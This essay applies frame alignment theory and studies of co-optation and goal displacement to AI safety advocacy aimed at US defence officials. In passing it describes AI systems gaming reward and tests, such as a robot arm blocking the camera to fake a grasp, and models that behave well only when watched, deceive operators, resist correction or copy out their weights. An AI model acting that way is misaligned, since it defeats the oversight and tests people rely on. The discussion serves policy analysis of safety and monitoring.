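# Frame bridging and AI safety advocacy in national security circles

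## The concern, the audience and the question

Frame bridging is a term from the sociology of social movements. A movement bridges frames when it links its own account of a problem to a similar account held by people with whom it has no connection. Some researchers and policy organizations have tried something similar with armed forces and intelligence agencies, mostly in the United States. They worry that an advanced AI system may act against its developers' intentions, and they describe this to defence officials as a problem of reliability, assurance or insider risk, terms those officials use every day. Whether this counts as bridging, or as one of three related processes that sociologists distinguish from it, depends on how much the two sides agreed on at the start.

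### Misalignment, misuse and malfunction

Suppose a telephone company trains an AI assistant to handle complaints and rewards it for every complaint that closes without a further call. The managers want problems solved, but the assistant may learn to send customers through so many forms that they give up, and its figures will still look excellent. This could happen without an attack, an instruction to wear customers down, or a malfunction.

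This is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend, with no hostile person directing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two routes to it. In goal misspecification, the developer sets a goal that only approximates the real one, as the telephone company did. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong general lesson from its training. For example, researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

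The serious worry is that far more capable systems might conceal what they are doing and resist correction until nobody can stop them, an outcome usually called loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that experts disagree about it. Some consider human extinction a plausible result. Others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

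Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, written at Google DeepMind, sort AI risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user is the adversary, for instance a hacker who gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary. Mistakes involve no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line and causes a blackout because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They define misalignment as requiring the system to cause harm "knowingly", which would be hard to establish, but they stretch the word to cover even an "instinctive" bias left by training. They concede that the areas overlap, since a misaligned system might enlist a malicious person to smuggle out its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

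Fixing misalignment can make misuse worse, because a system that faithfully does what its operator wants will do so for a malicious operator too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think some approaches could in principle avoid the trade-off. So an official's work on one of these problems does not by itself address the other.

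Malfunction is the category defence organizations know best. In 1991 a software error in the timing system of a Patriot missile battery caused it to miss an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, starts from such failures in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment for national security readers, and then explains why misalignment differs. A merely incapable system gets safer as it improves, but a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets may only get better at finding them. Tests may miss the fault, because a system with the wrong objective can behave correctly as long as the test conditions resemble its training. An unreliable system may recover from its errors, while a misaligned one may keep pursuing the wrong objective and counteract attempts to correct it.

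These are arguments more than measurements, but one experiment illustrates the point about testing. Researchers used human feedback to train a robotic arm to grasp objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp to the people watching through the camera. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies complain in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that people often confuse such cases with ordinary errors. They write that a chatbot's accidental falsehoods can do serious harm but are generally failures of reliability, not attempts to evade oversight.

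### An audience that starts from an adversary

Armed forces and intelligence services exist because other states and groups may do harm on purpose. Their staff therefore tend to begin a risk assessment by asking who might attack, what the attacker wants and what the attacker can do.

Work on AI security shows the habit. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked what the field should do. They rated a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as most important. Dangers from the AI systems themselves also made the lists. Threat modelling for "AI self-attacks", in which a system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it, came fifth for cost-effectiveness. The rankings call for some caution because several authors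 work for companies that sell the kind of services the agenda recommends, and staff of one of these companies, Irregular, helped design the interviews. The paper discloses this, and RAND put it through independent review.

Rules on insider threats also assume a human opponent, or at least a human culprit. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that most American definitions of an insider refer to "a person" or "personnel". These definitions may not cover an AI model with authorized access to a classified network.

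The military has a safety tradition that does not depend on having an enemy. Failures like those of the Patriot drove decades of investment in testing. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that the American standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, aims at "eliminating hazards, where possible" and at minimizing the rest. The standard also defines thresholds for acceptable risk. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, accuses the technologists of substituting ill-defined "alignment" frameworks for these established military ones, and calls the result "safety revisionism". The objection is strongest where someone offers alignment as a goal without naming a threshold that a system could fail to meet.

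Reliability and governability are among the terms that recur in writing for this audience. A reliable system dependably does what its designers built it to do. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) defines reliability, for an AI model, as a propensity to behave as developers or deployers intend. It pairs reliability with governability, which means that people can control the model and disengage it if necessary. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, chose this definition of reliability itself, and the wording already leans towards alignment because it covers what the model is disposed to do, whereas an engineer's reliability figure records how often a device fails.

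Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system will meet its requirements in its intended use. Test and evaluation (T&E) supplies much of the evidence. Developmental testing takes place under controlled conditions and operational testing under realistic ones. Tamper-resistance is a design's ability to withstand attempts to alter or extract what is inside. One of Gekker and colleagues' priorities is a tamper-resistant hardware module that would guard a model's weights against theft or misuse. The term implies an intruder. A misaligned model inside such a module would still be misaligned, although the module might make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

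### Safety and security

Recent authors draw the line between safety and security in two ways. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) draws it by intention. It defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm, and security as resilience against intentional attack, which involves an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. In its example, Alice sends Bob a message that noise on the line may corrupt. She attaches a checksum, a short number that she computes from the text and that Bob computes again on arrival. If the numbers differ, he knows that something went wrong. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against Eve.

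Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, instead distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm, using a formulation from the assurance researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. Safety concerns harm that a system may do to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment may do to the system. Zhao acknowledges that this is not a complete definition.

Misalignment is a safety problem on either test, because Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives among the non-malicious failures and the harm runs outward from the system. Some of the remedies, however, come from security. As a second line of defence in case training fails to produce an aligned model, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. Because the treatment belongs partly to security, advocates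 have an honest reason to talk to security people, but it also becomes easy to forget in those conversations that the concern originated in safety.

Some languages do not mark the difference. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Zhao gives an example of the problem this may cause. The makers of a self-driving car claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified, but an attacker could still slip in a software update that changes how the car perceives the road. If the review papers call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was thorough, and never ask for a model of the attacker. The Center for AI Policy claims in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that English is one of the few languages with separate words for the two, but it offers no survey to support this.

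English speakers therefore have to choose between "safety" and "security", and the choice has political weight. Commenting on the British government's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the Center observed that for some people "AI safety" had come to include emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. It also warned that focusing only on misuse is like worrying about who flies an airplane while ignoring whether the airplane is sound. Safety specialists also have reservations about mixing the terms. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that defence has historically kept safety cases and security cases apart. A safety engineer would be surprised by the idea of a "national security safety case", which some alignment researchers use.

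### Who the advocates are and what they seek

The advocates include technical researchers, such as those at Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and policy organizations, such as the AI Policy Network and the Center for a New American Security. Staff of AI companies also take part, as authors or advisers. Some advocates come from the national security audience itself. Steven Kelly, who co-wrote *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), served at the FBI and on the staff of the National Security Council. Younger people are joining too. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a policy fellowship with ideas spanning cybersecurity, biosecurity and national security. The number of applicants shows an appetite for policy work, but not how many of them care about misalignment in particular.

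AI safety advocates want national security agencies to fund safety research. CNAS argues that competition leaves AI companies little reason to pay for alignment research that brings no immediate advantage, and that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and its intelligence counterpart IARPA could do so instead. Advocates also want the government to use its authority as a buyer to set conditions on AI systems. Apollo Research proposes that defence contracts for prototypes include acceptable failure rates on tests for scheming, in which an AI system pursues misaligned goals while appearing to comply.

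Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on classified American networks and that GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform, has passed 1.3 million users. The agencies that run those networks decide what a model may read and do, which helps determine how much damage a misaligned system could cause.

Loss of control has also drawn attention from both parties. In September 2025, Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that names it as a possible AI incident. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take this as a sign that policymakers now regard loss of control as a genuine national security concern. One bill with two sponsors is thin evidence for such a broad claim, and they also describe a large gap in understanding. After two tabletop exercises, they concluded that policymakers lacked a general awareness of what loss of control is, and they remark that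 people in AI policy often place it close to science fiction. They responded by recasting it in the method that intelligence agencies use to track and warn of coming threats.

Advocates who use the language of national security to argue for caution are adopting vocabulary that others already use to argue for speed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google and Amazon all appealed to national security in their submissions on the federal government's AI Action Plan. It warns that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, the case against regulation becomes almost impossible to resist.

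### Frames, and the question in two forms

A frame is a shared way of interpreting a situation. Sociologists divide a movement's frame into a diagnosis (the problem and its cause), a remedy (the proposed solution) and a motive (the reason to act). For misalignment, the diagnosis is that training can give an AI system goals nobody chose, even when no enemy is involved. The remedy is research into how to train and check such systems, and restraint in deploying them until the checks are good enough. The motive is the scale of the possible harm.

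An audience can accept one part of a frame and reject another. The US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026, as quoted by CNAS, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department's strategists used the advocates' term, "alignment", and granted that it may be imperfect, but drew the opposite conclusion about restraint.

We can therefore ask whether this kind of advocacy persuades its audience at all, which budgets, test requirements and laws may show, and whether the audience has been persuaded of the original concern. Suppose an agency hears a briefing on misalignment and then buys tamper-resistant hardware to keep foreign spies away from its models. The briefing has had an effect, but the agency has mainly addressed theft. If it instead tests whether a model would deceive its own operators with no outsider involved, it has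 acted on the concern about misalignment. Either response could appear in the agency's budget as "AI assurance".

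## What frame alignment theory says about borrowing an audience's language

The theory of frame alignment began as an account of how movements recruit. In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986) draw on field research among two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. They argue that people take part in a movement only if their interests, values and beliefs fit its activities, goals and ideology to some degree. They call this fit frame alignment and treat it as necessary for any participation, however slight. It is not sufficient, since a person may agree with a movement completely and still not take part. Alignment may also be temporary, because in their account people keep renegotiating it with one another.

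Bridging is the first of four ways a movement can achieve alignment. In amplification, the movement stresses or clarifies a value or belief the audience already holds. In extension, it widens its own frame to include concerns of the audience that were not originally its own. Transformation is the most ambitious, because the movement tries to replace the audience's understanding of the problem with a new one.

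Applying this to defence officials is an inference. Later work such as *Aligning Hare Krishna* kept to the original subject and treated frame alignment as necessary for recruiting people to a religious movement. Advocates who brief an official on misalignment want a budget line, a test requirement or a contract clause, which the official usually needs a superior's approval to grant. They do not ask the official to join anything. The claim that frame alignment is necessary does not carry over either. An agency might buy the test that AI alignment researchers recommend because it distrusts a contractor's workmanship, without any frame alignment.

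There are still grounds for the inference. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review of the field by two of the theory's original authors, describes alignment as a way to reach "prospective resource providers" as well as recruits, and an agency that funds research is such a provider. *The Dynamics of Frame-bridging* uses the theory to explain government policy, attributing the Scottish Government's refusal of new nuclear power stations partly to deliberate bridging between environmental, pacifist and independence campaigners. But those campaigners bridged to one another and the policy followed, which is quite different from addressing a ministry in its own terms.

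### The condition in the definition of bridging

Benford and Snow define bridging as the linking of frames that are "ideologically congruent but structurally unconnected". The people who hold these frames already agree about the issue but have no organization or channel in common, so bridging puts them in contact without anyone having to change their mind. In one example from the review, West German activists who opposed the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund linked their campaign to peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. Benford and Snow suspect that bridging is among the most common movement strategies, though they admit that few researchers have studied it systematically.

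AI safety advocates and defence officials already share some beliefs but not others. Both hold that a weapon should do what its commander intends. Defence is divided on whether a system can cause serious harm with no enemy behind it, since its system-safety engineers assume it can, while its insider-threat rules are written about people. On restraint, the Defense Department's January 2026 strategy took the opposite position from the advocates. A briefing that relies on the shared belief about commanders' intent is frame bridging, but only for that belief. If the speaker treats the official's nod as agreement with the rest of the frame, the speaker is assuming a congruence that may not exist.

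Advocates also have a motive to see agreement where there is little. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied people who bring international human rights ideas into local settings. *Transnational ideas and local culture (2009)*, a review of her book on gender violence, reports that these translators construct similarities rather than build on existing ones, and dress the foreign ideas in what Merry calls "familiar costumes". If translation usually works this way, the advocate's effort may create the congruence that was supposed to separate bridging from the other processes, which makes that condition hard to apply.

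Benford and Snow partly allow for this when they discuss how ideas spread between cultures. The similarity between sender and receiver sometimes has to be constructed. They call it strategic fitting when the sender tailors an idea to the host culture, and strategic selection when the host picks out what it wants and adapts it. Presenting a misaligned model as an insider risk looks like fitting. The Defense Department's use of "alignment" when arguing for speed looks more like selection, and the advocates had no control over it.

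### One claim in four versions

The claim that a capable model may pursue unintended ends and behave well only while being tested is a diagnosis. Advocates usually propose better tests and restraint as the remedy and cite the scale of the possible harm as the motive. The table gives an illustrative version of the message for each frame alignment process.

| Process | What a defence audience would hear | Diagnosis | Remedy | Motive |
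|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | "Your testers and our researchers share a worry. A capable model may pursue unintended ends and behave well only while tested, and by the time it shows, nobody may be able to stop it. Neither of us would field it before we can tell, so let us pool our methods." | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Amplification | "Commanders must stay in command. A capable model may pursue unintended ends and behave well only while tested, so test it under realistic conditions and keep a way to switch it off." | Survives | Survives in part: better tests, but no delay | Narrows to the authority of commanders |
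| Extension | "A model that passes its tests may still turn on its operators, because of its training or because a foreign service tampered with it. Tests for hidden behaviour help with both, and let you field AI with confidence ahead of China." | Survives beside a second cause | Survives in part: tests, but with speed in place of restraint | Gives way to competition with China |
| Transformation | "You ask who the enemy is and whether the system passed. Here there may be no enemy, and a pass may show only that the model recognized the test. Until we can tell, keep it out of any role where losing control of it would be a catastrophe." | Survives | Survives | Survives |

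Bridging and transformation both preserve the whole frame. Bridging can do this because the listener already agrees, while transformation requires the listener to give up two working assumptions, that danger implies an adversary and that a passed test is permission to proceed. Amplification and extension require less of the listener because the advocate adjusts the message instead. That makes them attractive for a single briefing, but adjusting the message drops parts of the frame.

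Amplification can hide a great deal about the speaker. Benford and Snow cite a study of American white separatists who tried to shed the stigma of white supremacy by talking about "love", "pride" and "heritage preservation". Most listeners share these values, but the words revealed little about the separatists' programme. An AI safety advocate who talks only about keeping commanders in command may have a respectable programme, but an official cannot infer from that phrase that it includes keeping some models out of service.

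Extension is also difficult because a diagnosis limits which remedies seem reasonable. Benford and Snow report some evidence for this but call it an open empirical question. Once advocates name tampering as a second possible cause, they invite remedies for it, such as vetting data suppliers and guarding the hardware. An agency knows how to do these things and can report them as finished. It may then consider the matter closed, even though none of these measures would catch a model whose training alone gave it the wrong goal.

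People can also agree that something is wrong and still act against the wrong cause. In a survey that Benford and Snow describe, Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government or at politics in general. Similarly, the extended version might convince an official that AI models can deceive their operators, but the official might still focus on stopping foreign sabotage.

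According to the research on frame extension, movements that tried it also quarrelled internally over ideological purity, efficiency and turf, as nuclear disarmament groups did in Benford's research. In the nineteenth-century American labour movement, supporters themselves extended the frame until the leaders found it unpalatable. AI safety advocates could face a similar problem if an agency adopted tests for hidden behaviour and then cited the results as a reason to deploy sooner.

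Transformation is the process the theory explains least. Benford and Snow found few studies that dealt with it explicitly. Their main example is a Black feminist collective that set out to overturn myths about rape and used FBI statistics and social science research to support its case without softening its diagnosis. An advocate could likewise use the Pentagon's own test data to argue that a passed test proves less than the Pentagon assumes.

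Even when an advocate conveys the motive intact, it can make people feel less able to act on it. This happened to activists in the American nuclear disarmament movement who stressed how severe and urgent the threat was. According to Benford and Snow, they overcame it by appealing to duty. An official who hears that AI may permanently escape human control could reasonably ask what a procurement office is supposed to do about it, so an advocate who uses the strongest version of the motive needs to offer a remedy that the office can carry out.

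### Why a message convinces

Resonance is how convincing and important a frame is to its audience. Benford and Snow divide it into credibility and salience, each with three components.

Consistency, the first component of credibility, means that an organization's claims agree with each other and with its conduct. The anti-abortion group Operation Rescue professed nonviolence but used tactics that broke with the nonviolent tradition, and one study found that this limited its prospects of wider support. A defence official may notice a similar contradiction when an AI company sells advanced models that its own staff warn could escape control. An organization that asks the public for a slowdown but tells the Pentagon that its tests will speed up deployment also risks appearing inconsistent, because officials can read both statements.

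Empirical credibility depends on whether the audience can see something in the world as evidence for the claim, not on whether the claim is true. Benford and Snow's extreme example is the Heaven's Gate group, whose members killed themselves in the belief that a spacecraft was following a comet. For a defence audience, a recorded failure in a system it has bought will probably count for more than an agent that chased a coin in a game. The claim that a model may behave well only while tested is hard to support with test results, because one would expect good results from both such a model and a sound one. A test engineer may object that no result could ever refute the claim. The advocate can answer by naming a test that would distinguish the two kinds of model, such as comparing a model's conduct when it has signs of being watched with its conduct when it has none.

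A speaker's credibility depends on how the audience sees their status and expertise. Peace groups used to bring former members of the defence establishment, including Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, to their rallies. Steven Kelly's years at the FBI and the National Security Council could lend similar credibility to a paper on loss of control. Audiences will listen to a trusted speaker whichever version of the message the speaker gives, so credentials don't prevent the losses in the table.

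One component of salience is centrality, or how essential the frame's values and beliefs are to the audience's life. An officer's central concerns likely include the mission, the lives of the people under their command and the ability to deter an opponent. A model with unintended goals threatens all of these, but only indirectly, and an official with a fixed budget may rank a known foreign threat above it. Frame extension aims to raise centrality by linking the AI safety message to that foreign threat.

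A frame's appeal also depends on how well it fits the audience's experience. The defence audience should be receptive, since many officers have watched a unit tidy up for an inspection and relax when the inspector left. The comparison conveys the diagnosis accurately, because no enemy is involved and the inspection itself produces the good behaviour. But experience can work against a frame. Benford and Snow quote research on Czech women who rejected the goal of equality after communism, partly because the unpopular communist state had imposed paid work on them. Officials who have spent years filling in compliance forms may similarly associate "assurance" with paperwork and delay.

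The last component is fit with cultural narratives. American defence institutions have well-known stories about surprise attack, traitors in trusted positions and falling behind a rival. The traitor story suits a model that hides its aims, although it implies a human motive such as greed or loyalty to another state. The story about falling behind supports moving faster. Most people know the story of machines escaping control from science fiction, which may make the diagnosis easy to grasp but hard to take seriously.

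Benford and Snow use the word "hypothetically" when they introduce the expected effect of each of these components. They found little research on consistency and no direct test of how much centrality matters. They cite many studies that support the importance of fit with cultural narratives, but also one in which the civil rights movement's "rights" frame prevailed because of who controlled the funding and whom political elites favoured or repressed. The defence audience pays for much of the research that advocates want, so a frame could spread among advocates because it attracts grants, whether or not it persuades anyone.

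### What resonance costs

Ferree (2003) argues in *Resonance and Radicalism* that advocates should not always seek as much resonance as they can get, although the six components might suggest otherwise. The paper compares the abortion debates in the United States and in West Germany, later unified Germany. Feminists in both countries could argue that women, like men, are entitled to make their own decisions without state interference, or that women need protection from poverty, exploitation and other pressures before they can decide freely.

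In each country, the highest court had made one of these arguments much easier to use. In 1973 the US Supreme Court based abortion rights on privacy. Four years later it held that the Constitution offers no remedy for a woman who cannot afford the procedure. The West German constitutional court ruled in 1975 that the state must protect the fetus, but accepted that social need could make it intolerable to require a woman to continue a pregnancy. Ferree calls such institutionally anchored ways of thinking a discursive opportunity structure. She defines a frame as resonant when it and that structure support each other, and as radical when they contradict each other. The same argument can therefore be resonant in one country and radical in the other.

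Ferree drew on 2,618 articles published between 1970 and 1994 in two American and two German newspapers, and on interviews with spokespeople for 25 organizations. The feminists who reached the mainstream press in each country were largely those whose arguments matched the court's reasoning. These arguments stressed individual choice in the United States and women's need for protection in Germany. Both had drawbacks. The privacy argument gave poor American women no claim to public money for an abortion. In Germany, speakers who wanted to remove the stigma from abortion became marginal. The 1994 German law still defined abortion as a crime, although the state would not prosecute it in the first trimester if the woman had received counselling.

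For a defence audience, the equivalent of a court ruling would be its standards and strategies, some of which conflict. An argument about hazards should be resonant in an office that works from the military's system-safety standard. The same argument, extended to call for delay, is radical in an office that follows the January 2026 strategy. Ferree's results suggest that advocates who gain a hearing by leaving out calls for restraint may make it harder for colleagues who still make them, because those colleagues will then look extreme even by the standards of their own side. Her evidence comes from newspapers, where journalists choose whom to quote. In closed briefings, officials choose whom to invite, which could make the selection stronger, but her study cannot show whether it does.

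Ferree also insists that some speakers choose to be radical. They accept losing the immediate argument because they hope to change the terms of later debate. By that standard, advocates have not necessarily failed if they get no funding after telling a sceptical general that a passed test may mean nothing.

Her work shows what happens to the ideas and people that a resonant message leaves out. Peggy Levitt and Sally Engle Merry studied what happens to the ideas it includes. In *Vernacularization on the Ground* (2009), they looked at how women's organizations put global ideas about women's rights into local terms, and they described a resonance dilemma. Ideas that fit local beliefs win acceptance more easily, but the better they fit, the less they challenge the arrangements that the organizations set out to change. According to a grant abstract for the research, reproduced on Grantome, the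 sites were in India, China, Nigeria and Peru, and the researchers expected local movements to negotiate a compromise between the global and local frameworks instead of adopting the human rights framework whole.

The dilemma affects some parts of the misalignment frame more than others. Advocates lose little by calling for more realistic operational testing in the military's own terms, because the call fits what the military already believes and the tests could expose a misaligned model even if the agency ordered them for some other reason. The dilemma applies to restraint and to the idea that a model may defeat the test itself, because an official who accepts either has to work differently afterwards.

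### The circularity problem

The most damaging criticism of the theory came from one of its founders. In *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, Benford (1997) complained that researchers tended to pick a movement that had mobilized people successfully, identify its frames, and conclude that the frames had caused the success. They rarely studied failures. Benford conceded that the field had not shown that frames affect mobilization at all. Researchers had instead named many frames, including "killer drunk" and "feuding neighbors", with no agreed way of measuring any of them.

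Resonance is especially open to this objection. If the only sign that a frame resonated is that it succeeded, then resonance cannot explain the success. Three years later Benford and Snow acknowledged that studies of contests between frames had revealed little about who wins, beyond the tautology that the winners' frames resonated most. The same circular reasoning is easy to fall into with AI policy. An observer might see an agency fund work on AI assurance and conclude, from the funding alone, that the language of assurance resonated.

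Ferree's method avoids this problem because she used court decisions to identify what would be resonant, then looked separately at what speakers said and who got into the newspapers. A researcher studying a defence agency could first read its standards and directives, use them to predict which parts of the misalignment frame it would accept, and only then look at what it did. This improves on the usual account because the prediction could turn out wrong. In *Protesters On Message?*, Ketelaars (2015) instead compared demonstrators' frames with those of movement organizations and the mass media, which made it possible to look for alignment and not find it.

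Some comparative evidence exists on the effects of framing. Benford and Snow describe a study of 15 homeless organizations in eight American cities, in which researchers found six combinations of conditions that had led to the organizations' results. A well-developed diagnosis or remedy appeared in more of these combinations than any other condition did, and no other condition appeared in more than three. The study is more relevant to AI safety advocates than most because it concerned results rather than recruitment, but Benford and Snow say that a single study is hardly conclusive. The more recent *Scope Mismatch (2021)* gives a reason for caution about bridging in particular. It compared campaigns against American military sites and found that similar bridging strategies had led to movements of very different sizes.

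### Frames and ideologies

A second criticism is that the theory confuses what people say with what they believe. Oliver and Johnston, in *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research*, argue that scholars had begun to use "frame" as another word for ideology, by which they mean a system that combines a theory of how society works with values and norms for action. Their example is again abortion. Both sides of the American debate adopted a rights frame, one for the fetus's right to life and the other for the woman's right to control her own life. Anyone who looked only at the frame would think the two sides had something important in common.

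"Control" could be a word of this kind in defence. An alignment researcher who says that humans must keep control of AI may mean that nobody should deploy a model whose goals they cannot check. A programme manager may mean that a system is ready to deploy once it has an off switch and an accountable officer. The two could write a joint statement without noticing that they disagree about what deployment requires.

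Oliver and Johnston also observe that bridging, amplification and extension take the audience's beliefs largely as given. The theory treats activists as marketers who repackage their ideas without changing their own thinking. They argue that people have to learn an ideology, through education, repeated contact and time. If they are right, one briefing in the audience's language can at best begin to teach an official about misalignment. A fellowship that places a researcher in an agency for a year, or a course for test engineers, would have a better chance of conveying the theory behind the diagnosis. The fellowship would also expose the researcher to the agency's ideology, which could change the researcher's own views, a possibility that the marketing account omits.

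In their reply, *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology*, Snow and Benford agree that frames and ideologies are different things and that they had glossed over the relation between them. They deny that they ever wanted to discard ideology, and point out that their 1986 definition of alignment includes the word. They also object that their critics treat a frame as a fixed object in somebody's head, when the theory is about framing, an activity in which people argue, reason and negotiate with one another. They see ideologies as cultural material that framing draws on and that limits what framing can produce.

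Snow and Benford make the stronger case about what they intended, but they don't resolve the practical difficulty, since people can negotiate a shared phrase and still hold opposed theories. Their most useful evidence for the defence case is research on American values which found that people hold many contradictory beliefs and feel no irresistible pressure to make them consistent. An official may sincerely believe both that a model must never act against its commander's intent and that it must enter service before a rival's does. In that case the advocate has no single ideology to match, and agreement on the first belief predicts little about what the official will do when a test result threatens the delivery date.

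## What research on goal displacement and co-optation predicts

Frame alignment theory deals with how a speaker wins over an audience. An agency that has been won over may pay for tests, hire some of the advocates and write their terms into its rules. The two sides may then work together for years, and the original aim can get lost. Sociologists who study organizations have described two ways this happens. In goal displacement, an organization's means, measures or survival replace the goal its founders set. In co-optation, an institution absorbs its challengers, or their language, in a way that weakens the challenge.

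An AI safety organization that works for the military could undergo both goal displacement and co-optation. A military office that takes up the organization's ideas could also lose sight of their purpose. The classic studies are about a socialist party, government clerks, farm policy and neighbourhood mediation, so some of their arguments fit this case better than others.

### How survival becomes the goal

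The sociologist Robert Michels gave the best-known account in a 1911 book on political parties. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), to which he had belonged from 1902 to 1907. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) describes the SPD as the world's first socialist party with a million members. Michels reasoned that if a few leaders controlled even a party that stood for revolution and for equality among its members, one could expect the same almost anywhere.

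In the extracts published as *Oligarchy*, Michels (1966) begins with a party that has too many members to meet and decide everything together. The members choose delegates, whom they control closely at first. Early leagues of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, and their representative needed a document signed by every member before he could negotiate with employers. As the party grows, its work begins to require specialized knowledge. Members who lack it cannot check what the delegates do, so they leave the work to salaried officials, who stay for years and come to see their posts as theirs by right.

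By then the officials also depend on the party for their living. In Germany, the party's local representatives at first kept their ordinary jobs and received little or no pay for party work, but full-time professionals later replaced most of them. Michels reports that of the 141 students in 1910–11 at the Berlin school that trained these professionals, 52 were already experienced employees of the labour movement, 49 got a post with the party or the unions as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. He adds that people who failed to get a post tended to become discontented with the party.

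An official with a post in the party has good reason to avoid anything that might provoke the state into banning it, including the revolution the party was supposed to bring about. According to the encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, the SPD's small elite came to treat the organization as an end in itself.

Michels claims both that leaders escape their members' control and that they give up the party's radical aim, but a leader could do either without the other. The argument about control hardly applies to most AI safety organizations, which have staff and donors instead of a mass membership, but the argument about livelihood does. If a group of 20 testers earns most of its income from one defence contract, its director may be as worried about misalignment as ever and still soften a report that would embarrass the client, because 20 salaries depend on the renewal. After a few renewals,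 the group may stop proposing studies the client would dislike.

Michels called his finding a law, but his evidence from the parties and unions of his time could not support one. The Jacobin article accepts a weaker version, that large parties tend to fall under the control of their full-time officials. It also observes that workers who take these posts typically stop being working class. A researcher who moves from an AI lab to a defence contractor might change in a similar way after gaining a security clearance, new colleagues, and a career that depends on what those colleagues think.

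### How rules become ends

Merton's 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), explains why officials stick to rules that have stopped serving their purpose. He argues that an effective bureaucracy needs its staff to behave predictably, so it demands strict devotion to the rules. This devotion leads officials to treat the rules as absolutes and stop relating them to a purpose. They then fail to adapt to cases the rule-makers did not foresee. Strict discipline therefore makes the office inefficient in those cases, even though it makes the office efficient in general.

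Merton thinks bureaucracies instil more devotion than they need, much as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Pensions and promotion by seniority reward people who conform. Officials also take pride in their craft and resist changes that outsiders impose, and Merton suspects that this pride matters more than their material interests.

His main example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen. Citizenship required five years of continuous residence, and the naturalization bureau decided that he had interrupted his by going to Antarctica. He had travelled on a ship flying the American flag, as a member of an American expedition, to an area that Americans claimed. But the bureau had no authority to decide whether the area was American soil, so it counted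 him as out of the country.

A military test office could make the same kind of mistake. Say the office adopts a test of whether an AI model deceives its operators, because somebody there is worried about misalignment. The test becomes part of a standard, and the testers learn to run it exactly as written. Later, they test a model that can recognize the test. The procedure has no step for this, so a tester can follow it correctly and report a pass even though the model may still deceive its operators in other settings.

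Merton also borrows the idea of trained incapacity, in which a skill that used to work leads people to respond wrongly when conditions change. In his example, chickens that have learned to come to a bell for food also come when the same bell is rung to slaughter them. An insider-threat investigator trained to look for debts, grudges and foreign contacts may be similarly unprepared for an insider that has none of these.

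Merton's essay relies on reasoning and anecdotes, so it doesn't show how often rules displace goals. Rigid rules can also protect a concern. An office that still runs the deception test because the standard requires it may catch a misaligned model even if everyone who understood the test has retired. A hurried commander will find it harder to waive a rule than to ignore a colleague's advice. Advocates who want this protection could ask for a deadline for the office to revise the test.

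### How measures replace aims

Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, connected displacement to the type of goal an organization has. An intangible goal, such as a better life for farming families, gives staff little help in deciding what to do next or judging whether last year's work succeeded. They still have to plan and report, so they turn to what they can count, such as meetings held or members enrolled. These figures gradually become the real targets even though the official goal stays the same. The argument is theoretical, but it is plausible for a well-run office because it doesn't require anyone to be cynical or lazy.

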